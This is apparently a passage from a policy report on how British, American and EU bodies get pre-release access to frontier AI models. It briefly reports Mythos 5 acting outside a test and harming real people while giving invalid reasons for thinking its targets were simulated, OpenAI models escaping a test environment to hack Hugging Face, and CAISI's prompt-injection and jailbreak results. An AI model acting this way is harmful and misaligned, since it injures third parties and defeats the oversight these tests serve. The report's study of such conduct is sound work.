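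The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its position and that developers could again give AISI early access. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI would keep testing the most powerful models before release. He credited close work with the United States and a recent summit of ministers and technology executives hosted by King Charles. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

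Some of these events are better supported by evidence than others. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1, and Narayan spoke on the record about the return to early testing. Reports of the White House request rely on unnamed officials, including a British one who confirmed it to Bloomberg on 25 September. The request probably caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, since the company's announcement mentioned coordination with the US government, but this is an inference, and Anthropic declined to comment to Politico.

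The American official also told Politico that reviewing models first had been US policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to Mythos, Fable and GPT-6 Astra, unless American agencies usually finished soon enough for AISI to test the models before launch too. If so, the order of testing was not new in September, and the difference was that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 before AISI's turn came.

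### How many models did AISI miss?

AISI definitely missed one model before launch, and may have missed three more.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | Did AISI have it before launch? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No | AISI's director |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes | Cabinet Office |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Unconfirmed | Press reports suggest not |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Unconfirmed | Press reports suggest not |

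The evidence on the last three is thin. Kelly (2026) counts Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic declined to submit, but the article's headline, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, presents withholding only as a possibility. Neither company replied to Kelly's request for confirmation before publication. Bloomberg's October account mentioned only Mythos as a model that Anthropic had not shared. AISI might have tested the others before the White House made its request, or received them late.

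The length of the interruption is uncertain too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put it at 17 days, the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. But Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. If the American policy was the reason, the interruption lasted at least 40 days.

Ministers could settle both questions by stating, after each major launch, whether AISI had access to the model beforehand and for how many days. This would not reveal test results or unannounced products. The government has instead given only general assurances. Chris Elmore, answering for the Foreign Office on 3 December, wrote that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament's *USA* (2026)). That could be true even if AISI did not test every such model.

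### Why rely on consent?

Voluntary access was quick to set up because AISI could start testing without waiting for Parliament to legislate. In its response to the science committee's 2024 report, the government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and promised to consult on binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models. It also promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, although SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* describes the aim as strengthening AISI's voluntary work with developers. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI.

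Consent can also produce better information. A law can force a company to hand over a model, but it is harder to force engineers to explain an odd result or help set up a test. Companies have reason to cooperate because they get expert testing from people with national security knowledge. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. According to the UK government, the findings also help companies decide how to release their models.

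Companies may be more open with AISI because it cannot punish them, and the institute has tried to preserve that position. On 12 October, the day Narayan confirmed the return of early access, it published the post *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which states that AISI "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It wants to develop best practice with industry, which could later inform formal technical standards. The timing does not show that AISI gave anything up to regain access, because the statement fits its role since 2023 and the post responds to commitments Burnham made at the United Nations in September. AISI also warns in the post that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their models. To study those risks, it will need more cooperation than it does to test a finished product.

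The autumn episode exposed a weakness in this case for consent. Despite nearly three years of good relations with the companies, AISI lost access to new models once the companies' own government objected. Diplomacy restored access within weeks, probably faster than a court could have ruled on a refusal, but it took lobbying by a minister and perhaps a royal summit. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have since signed ten principles for responsible development, also voluntary, that grew out of the summit, as LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

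### What would a legal right change?

An institute cannot report on a model it has not seen, and it may miss the models that matter most. The United States wanted to review new models first because of their security implications, so a hold of this kind is most likely to affect the most dangerous ones. Missing them would also distort the trends AISI reports. In the earlier invented example, adding a third model shortened the estimated doubling time from 4.6 months to 3.6. If the developer had withheld that model, AISI would have kept reporting 4.6 months.

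Support for a law grew during the autumn. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that on 14 September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI safety law and an oversight body "with teeth". The business committee's November report lists the lack of statutory powers for model access second among ten gaps. The government has also become more open to a law. In April, when an MP asked about mandatory safety assessments for AI with dangerous offensive capabilities, Narayan replied that rules for most AI should apply where people use it, in an answer also on Parallel Parliament. On 23 September Narayan (2026) told the business committee by letter that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The clause that would let the government inspect AI companies and test their systems followed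 in October.

But a legal right of access might not have secured Mythos 5.1 for AISI. Many product laws, like the EU's power to demand access to models, apply when a company sells something in the place they cover. Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a British law built the same way would not have covered it. The October clause might, if it applies to firms anywhere in the world, but Britain would have little leverage to enforce it, because banning the model from the British market would have no effect if it was not sold there.

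A law would probably have helped more with models that companies do sell in Britain. The White House made a request, which a company with a legal duty to AISI would have had a strong reason to refuse. If the White House had instead imposed binding export restrictions, as the US government did in June, a British law would only have forced companies to break one country's law or the other's, or they might have stopped selling in Britain.

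Security is a problem under either system. During AISI's July test, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which was then standard in its cyber tests but no longer is. After that, a developer could reasonably hesitate to hand over a model without safeguards. A law would therefore need to set security rules for the testers as well as duties for the companies.

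Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should rely less on privileged access. It could support the growth of British firms that check AI systems, maintain the open-source testing software that other institutes already use, and study neglected problems such as how to identify and trace AI agents. They also see an advantage in AISI belonging to neither AI superpower. Relying less on privileged access would make AISI more resilient, but it would not replace early testing. AISI could not have bought access to Mythos 5.1 as an ordinary customer, so it could not have tested the model without Anthropic's consent.

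When access requires a company's consent, the company can also choose who examines it. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. When the business committee asked for the full report, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the redacted parts were commercially sensitive and could help other developers. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that Anthropic could share the report in confidence, and asked for it by 11 December. His argument is persuasive, since AISI already receives secrets on similar terms.

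### Does dependence soften the findings?

AISI needs each developer's goodwill to get the next model, so it has a reason to be lenient with the current one. Knowing that they could lose access is enough to influence the institute's staff, even if the company never makes a threat.

The published record shows little softening. On 4 August AISI reported the July incident, which reflected badly on both Anthropic's model and AISI's own test design. It returned to the subject on 23 October, less than two weeks after early access resumed. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked people even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. The model also gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. Other companies'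 models did similar things, but the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5. AISI would be unlikely to have published these findings so soon after regaining access if it were anxious to please Anthropic.

Anthropic published its own assessment the same day, so the two organisations evidently coordinated. Anthropic may only have had a chance to correct errors, but outsiders cannot compare AISI's drafts with the final versions. Nor can they know which results AISI decided not to publish. AISI had other reasons for leaving company names out of its first trends report, but doing so also protected companies whose safeguards failed quickly from embarrassment.

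Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI exactly four weeks after the institute's August report. Nothing published connects the two events, and the White House request is a better explanation because it also covered OpenAI. But a developer that withheld a model in retaliation could give the same commercial or security reasons as any other developer. A legal right to test models would stop developers from withholding them, at least when the models are on sale in Britain. Giving AISI a budget and a director that ministers could not easily change would also help, because the government runs the institute and also wants good relations with these companies.

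## How does the United States government learn what developers are building?

Most leading developers are American, but federal officials have little more formal power to inspect their models than British officials do. As of December 2026, no federal statute requires a company to show the government a frontier model before releasing it. President Donald Trump revoked the 2023 order that required developers to report their largest training runs, and the laws that now require developers to make filings are state laws. Federal agencies learn about models mainly through voluntary agreements with developers and through a testing framework that the White House has kept secret. Export controls also give them leverage that Britain lacks. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used these controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

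### CAISI's mandate and means

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* describes CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing. The centre leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons as the main examples. AISI also tests for abilities that could help a model evade human control, which NIST's description does not mention.

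Some of CAISI's other tasks concern international competition. It compares American systems with those of adversaries, looks for backdoors in foreign models, and represents American interests against foreign regulation that it considers burdensome. Its priorities became clearer in June 2025, when the Commerce Department changed its name from the US AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's complaint that officials had long used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security".

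Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with the institute in August 2024, and other leading developers joined later. Funding was limited from the start. Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on the institute in the 2024 fiscal year, while AISI now has £66 million a year. NIST's page lists no current budget or staff number for CAISI, so outsiders cannot easily judge how many models it could test at once. CAISI also stopped publishing research in the autumn of 2026, which left outsiders with less information about its work.

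### What CAISI found about Chinese models

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese open-weight models are the fullest public evidence of how the center works. The first large one, published on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, the updated R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private.

The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One of the American models also matched the performance of DeepSeek's best model at a 35% lower average cost, despite DeepSeek's reputation for low prices.

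The gap was wider in the security tests. CAISI tested whether outsiders could hijack AI agents by planting malicious instructions in material the agents had to read. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents on the American frontier models. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

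This comparison warrants caution. Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous, and CAISI has an interest in that conclusion because its mandate includes promoting American technology. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, but published no matching test for American political bias.

The jailbreak figures are of limited use for predicting what a determined attacker could do, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whether gpt-oss or R1, can train it to stop refusing. The hijacking result matters more to ordinary businesses, which would use a model as supplied and whose agents could be made to follow an attacker's instructions.

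When CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, the American models ran without their usual safeguards, so the practical advantage of using an American model for an attack is smaller than the scores suggest. CAISI has also assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. With models like these, CAISI finds out what a developer has built no earlier than anyone else does.

### The order of June 2026

The government can hope for earlier warning about American models, and Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 made that seem urgent. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), the White House invited AI executives to the signing of an AI executive order in late May, then abruptly postponed it. Trump signed a nearly identical text, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

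The executive order gave three agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The agencies were the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for developers. The NSA administers the benchmarks, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

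Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that a developer may then ask whether its unreleased model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", who use their early access to help protect critical infrastructure. The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, and the public may have to wait longer. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that the May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. The signed version also added the commerce secretary to the officials consulted.

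Whether the framework covers a model depends only on the model's cyber capabilities. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking might fall outside it, although CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements.

Because the threshold depends on a classified benchmark, a company cannot score its own model and has to ask the government whether the model is covered. The public cannot tell which models are covered either. If the threshold were based on training compute, a company could do the calculation itself.

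Section 3(c) of the order clarifies what "voluntary" means by stating that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, and the order invokes none. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the disclaimer matters less than the benchmark, because a mandatory system would need a government test for when a model has become dangerous. A future Congress could attach legal duties to the benchmark.

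### Anthropic's withdrawal and OpenAI's limited release

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) calls the result a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, probably because it could not quickly check each user's nationality. It restored them on 1 July, after 19 days.

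American export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether this "deemed export" theory fits AI models. The output a model might produce for a foreign user does not exist yet, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access is not a release. The department could in principle have placed the models themselves on its control list, but in May 2025 it rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created a category for model weights.

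Officials also had no agreed standard to apply, because the benchmark was not due until 1 August. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the new system "arbitrary" and "post-hoc", but agrees with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Fable was already public when the department acted. The government has not explained whether testing before release had missed the problem, nobody had acted on the results, or the concern arose only afterwards.

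Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners after showing the government its plans and the model's capabilities. The company said the government had requested the limited release and knew who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because OpenAI had planned an open launch. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI believes such a process should not become "the long-term default".

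According to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI. For those 12 days, officials could know what the model could do and which organisations were using it. They could not have learned who was using it from a test or a technical report.

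### Is this a licensing system?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wrote that article and developed the argument in the legal publication Lawfare. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. He accepts that no single step created it, but argues that in practice the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who can use it early and when the public gets it. What happened to Anthropic gives other developers a reason not to refuse the government's requests.

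Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but mainly objects to acting without a statute or published rules. Under a secret framework, the White House could treat the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee. It could also hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own.

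Critics of regulation have reached a similar conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited release, describes the order as creating an involuntary preapproval system. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a government that can delay a company's revenue could demand concessions over the outputs of the company's models, and compares this with China's power over AI products.

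The administration relies on the order's wording, which rules out mandatory licensing, and on its stated preference for cooperation. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice-president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. On this view, OpenAI agreed to a reasonable request, and the export controls were a separate response to a security risk.

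"Licensing" is the right word only if developers must wait for approval before releasing a frontier model. OpenAI's case does not settle this, because the company agreed to wait and had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with Washington. Anthropic's case shows that refusing could hurt a developer, but governments can withdraw a dangerous product without licensing every product. In September, an American official explaining the hold on British testing said the United States reviewed "every new frontier model" first, which is better evidence for Conner. If that was accurate, developers face something close to a licence, without the published criteria or right of appeal that a licensing law would normally provide.

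According to Just Security, courts would probably stop any attempt to enforce a permit requirement without a statute. That may be right, but a developer would first have to sue the government, which is also a major customer. Frontier models lose their lead within months, so the developer could win too late to benefit much.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies met their August deadline, but Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the non-profit Protect Democracy requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued.

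The lawsuit led the government to release 132 pages in September, but they contained little information. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes the disclosure as only "very partly" successful. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework itself, the terms on which companies join a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, the identity of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for these arrangements.

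On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director replied by letter that every record it had found was exempt. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, this was despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) counts 30 records and 60 pages in the index sent with the letter. One is a seven-page document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.

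The government withheld that document under three exemptions, which cover classified information, information protected by other laws, and privileged or deliberative material within the government. Keeping the benchmark secret is easy to justify, because its tasks could help attackers, and developers could train models to pass it. It is harder to see why the legal authority or the procedure must also be secret. The exemption for internal deliberation also seems to fit the draft executive order in the index better than it fits a framework that the White House had declared finished.

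Secrecy affects monitoring as well as accountability. Companies outside the framework may not know how to join, and Congress cannot easily judge whether 30 days is enough. Allied governments also lack information. Conner leaves open whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with them, the question AISI would most want answered after its experience in September.

### What the security agencies add

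The NSA's role in testing is part of a wider shift towards the security agencies. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. Intelligence agencies can learn things that CAISI cannot through a voluntary agreement, especially about foreign developers.

In a public advisory on 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models.

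A capability test such as CAISI's shows how good a Chinese model is, but not how its developer made it. An American developer may notice suspicious patterns in the use of its service without knowing who is behind them. An intelligence agency could connect such patterns across several companies and link them to a particular organisation, but outsiders can seldom check this kind of evidence.

The importance of distillation is also uncertain. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters cited one unnamed American official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in talks in July as a standard technique.

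How much Chinese developers depend on copying matters for the four-to-seven-month gap that AISI measured. If they depend on it heavily, delaying the release of an American model would also delay its imitators, and a review before release would give defenders more time. The delay would achieve less if Chinese developers could make the same progress alone.

### Auditors who answer to the companies

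In the autumn, the administration turned to the companies' own controls. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six developers signed an accord with Trump on 29 September covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

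The accord set no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) describes the deadlines that followed on 3 December. By the end of December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are to form internal teams to monitor model safety, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

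These pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no binding deadline. An outside auditor could see far more of a company than CAISI does during a model test, including how the company uses models internally. But none of the five published commitments requires a company to send its auditor's findings to the government, so officials will learn from the audits only what companies choose to pass on, unless the task force asks for more.

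### What Congress might require

Three proposals in Congress would give the government stronger rights. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ most in who does the testing, and therefore in how directly officials would learn the results.

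| Proposal | Who would test models | Government's role before release | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Could block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards | Bill from Representative Lori Trahan; not law |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Must approve an advanced model before release | Bill from Senator Adam Schiff; not law |
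| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Sets safety standards and can block release | Discussion draft with one Republican backer; not law |

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its original requirements, which included model cards (documents describing a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. The requirements varied with the developer's size. Under that version, the government would have received regular information from every large developer, but much of it would have come from the companies or from auditors.

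MONITOR goes further by requiring government approval before a company can release an advanced model. A company that withheld the necessary evidence would be unable to launch. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. With a statute, companies and the public could at least know what the rules were.

The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most direct information. Its evaluators would test models before developers used them internally and before public release. CAISI could also limit how fast developers' models gain capabilities and require specified levels of human oversight. Enforcing a limit on growth would require continuous measurement, because a test shortly before release would come too late to show whether a developer had complied.

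None of this is likely to happen soon. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor. Any bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, the rate AISI estimated in May, it would grow about 14-fold in those 18 months.

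## How does the EU AI Office learn about models with systemic risk?

The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, has legal powers that AISI and CAISI lack. A developer that sells in the EU must tell the Commission about a very large model, usually before training ends. It must also answer questions about the model and give evaluators access to it on demand. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then the Commission has questioned more than 30 companies, and it may soon open its first formal investigations. It has had less success in getting early access to models. The EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 about three months after its release, whereas AISI, relying only on the company's consent, had access before the release.

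### When must a developer notify the Commission?

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can check a planned model against this threshold before training, since the number of operations is usually estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

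Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is more than three times the threshold, so the developer must notify the Commission. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on the same data takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so its developer does not have to notify the Commission. With 15 trillion tokens, a model reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model would also reach it if trained on about 24 trillion tokens.

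The European Commission's annotated *Article 52* gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission, counted from the day the model meets the threshold or the day "it becomes known that it will be met". Developers usually know before the model meets the threshold because training takes considerable planning and they allocate the compute in advance, as the recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains.

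Suppose a company commits the computing power for the 400-billion-parameter model on 1 March and trains it at a steady pace for 90 days from 1 April. The company knows on 1 March how much compute it will use, so it must notify the Commission by 15 March. Training passes 10²⁵ operations on about 26 April, after 25 days. Even if the company learned of this only then, its deadline would be 10 May, seven weeks before training ended.

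No official in London or Washington has a right to hear about a model this early. But the notice only has to show that the model meets the threshold, so the Office learns that a large model is coming, and little about what it will be able to do.

A developer can argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the extra duties apply. Article 52(6) also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. This list is a simple form of model register.

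### Models below the threshold

The compute threshold misses some capable models. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward training compute. According to its technical report, DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold, yet DeepSeek reported that the model was about as good as the leading closed models of the time.

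The Commission can itself designate a model as having systemic risk under Article 52(4). Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which by the Commission's summary include capability evaluations, the number of users, scalability and access to tools. A model's autonomy can also count, which matters for AI agents. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but only after six months and with new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model if its developer failed to submit a required notification. It can change the compute threshold without a full legislative procedure.

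The Commission has to know about a model before it can designate it, and Article 68 provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to help with this. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026, according to its announcement *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Under Article 90, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel's members include Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, and Markus Anderljung, first author of *Frontier AI Regulation*.

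The panel has limited power to obtain information about models. Most of the experts work in universities, and the Act does not give them access to unreleased models. They can ask the Commission to question a developer, but under the implementing rules, the AI Office assesses whether to send the request (Springlex, *Article 16 Processing the request for assistance*). The European Commission convened a special meeting of the panel on 9 October 2026 to discuss recent losses of control over models, the difficulty of monitoring them, and AI that helps to build better AI. The Commission's description of the panel's work, updated in November, does not mention any qualified alerts.

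The Office can also learn from companies that build products on someone else's model. Article 89(2) lets them complain that the developer has broken its duties under Articles 53 to 55, and the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opened on 31 July. These companies may be the first to notice missing or incorrect documentation, but they seldom see a model before release. The developer's own staff do, so the Office's confidential whistleblower tool, launched at about the same time, could bring in earlier warnings.

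### From questions to fines

Once the Office is aware of a model, it can send the developer a formal request for information under Article 91. The request can cover documents the Act already requires the developer to keep and anything else the Commission needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information it seeks and a deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*.

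According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the Office can evaluate a model under Article 92, or appoint independent experts to do it, if the developer's answers are insufficient or the panel has sent a qualified alert about systemic risk. It can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Under Article 93 it can then require the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

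Article 101 backs these powers with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, points out that giving inaccurate information or refusing access to a model may lead to a fine.

An evaluation under Article 92 is a step in an investigation, better suited to a model that already worries the Office than to routine testing of every new model. The Act leaves routine testing to the developer, which must test a systemic-risk model before first putting it on the market but can use either its own staff or outsiders, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains.

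The Office also prefers to begin informally. The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers its "first tool of choice", and it held them throughout the year before it could fine developers. AISI's experience suggests that a conversation may well produce better information than a legal demand. But outsiders cannot tell what the Office asked or learned in these dialogues.

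### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out which documents developers should produce to meet these duties, and by when. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must show another way that they comply with the Act.

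Signatories first write a safety and security framework, which sets out how they will assess risks and decide whether those risks are acceptable. For each model, they then write a report that describes the model, its evaluations and its safeguards, and explains why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. The table gives the deadlines in the Code's original version.

| What signatories send to the AI Office | Deadline |
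|---|---|
| Safety and security framework | Complete within four weeks of notifying the Commission and two weeks before release; send within five business days of completion |
| Changes to the framework | Within five business days of confirming them |
| Model report | By the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the Office has an interim report and accepts the delay |
| Updated model report | Within five business days of confirming it; at least every six months for the company's most capable models, with some exceptions |
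| Incident: serious disruption of critical infrastructure | First report within two days of learning of it |
| Incident: serious cybersecurity breach | First report within five days |
| Incident: death of a person | First report within 10 days |
| Incident: serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | First report within 15 days |
| Later incident reports | At least every four weeks until the incident is resolved; final report within 60 days after that |

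In the earlier example, the company notifies the Commission on 15 March and completes its framework by 12 April. If it launches the model on 1 September, it can send the model report that same day. The Office would know the model's size almost six months in advance but might learn its capabilities only at launch, too late to ask for changes before release. If the company sends an interim report first, the full report could arrive three weeks after the public starts using the model.

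Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta is the most prominent developer that has not signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the duties in the table. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no big Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba. The Commission has told non-signatories to expect more requests for information. The Office may therefore end up asking them for much of what signatories send unprompted, but it will get this information later and only if it thinks to ask for it.

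In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Such a serious cyberattack would seem to fall under the five-day rule for reporting incidents. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. Incident reports go to the Office, not the public, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI filed one. If Benifei is right, either the most specific reporting duty in the EU's system failed in its first major case, or OpenAI did not think the duty applied to a test.

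### How the Office watches the market itself

Most of these documents are a developer's own account of its work. Three non-profit groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, make this their main complaint about the system in an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers declare, including how much compute they used and how their models scored. Compute is especially hard to check from outside. Even for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can count, outsiders know the number of training tokens only if the developer reveals it.

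The Office has some ways to find things out for itself. Its AI safety unit follows how the most advanced models deal with risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, began a project on how to decide which models pose systemic risk. The Commission has also sought contractors for technical help with AI safety, and one part of the contract covers evaluating AI agents. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission announced that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, would advise the Office on testing. Abate also sits on the scientific panel, so these two sources of advice partly overlap.

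In November 2026 the Office presented a review of recent developments in AI to the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies, civil society and academia. Uuk reports that the review covered capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. Two days later the AI Board, which represents the member states, discussed its own technological review. This comes close to the continuous measurement that Whittlestone and Clark proposed in 2021, and it reached national officials directly. But the Board meets only every few months and expects to meet next in early March.

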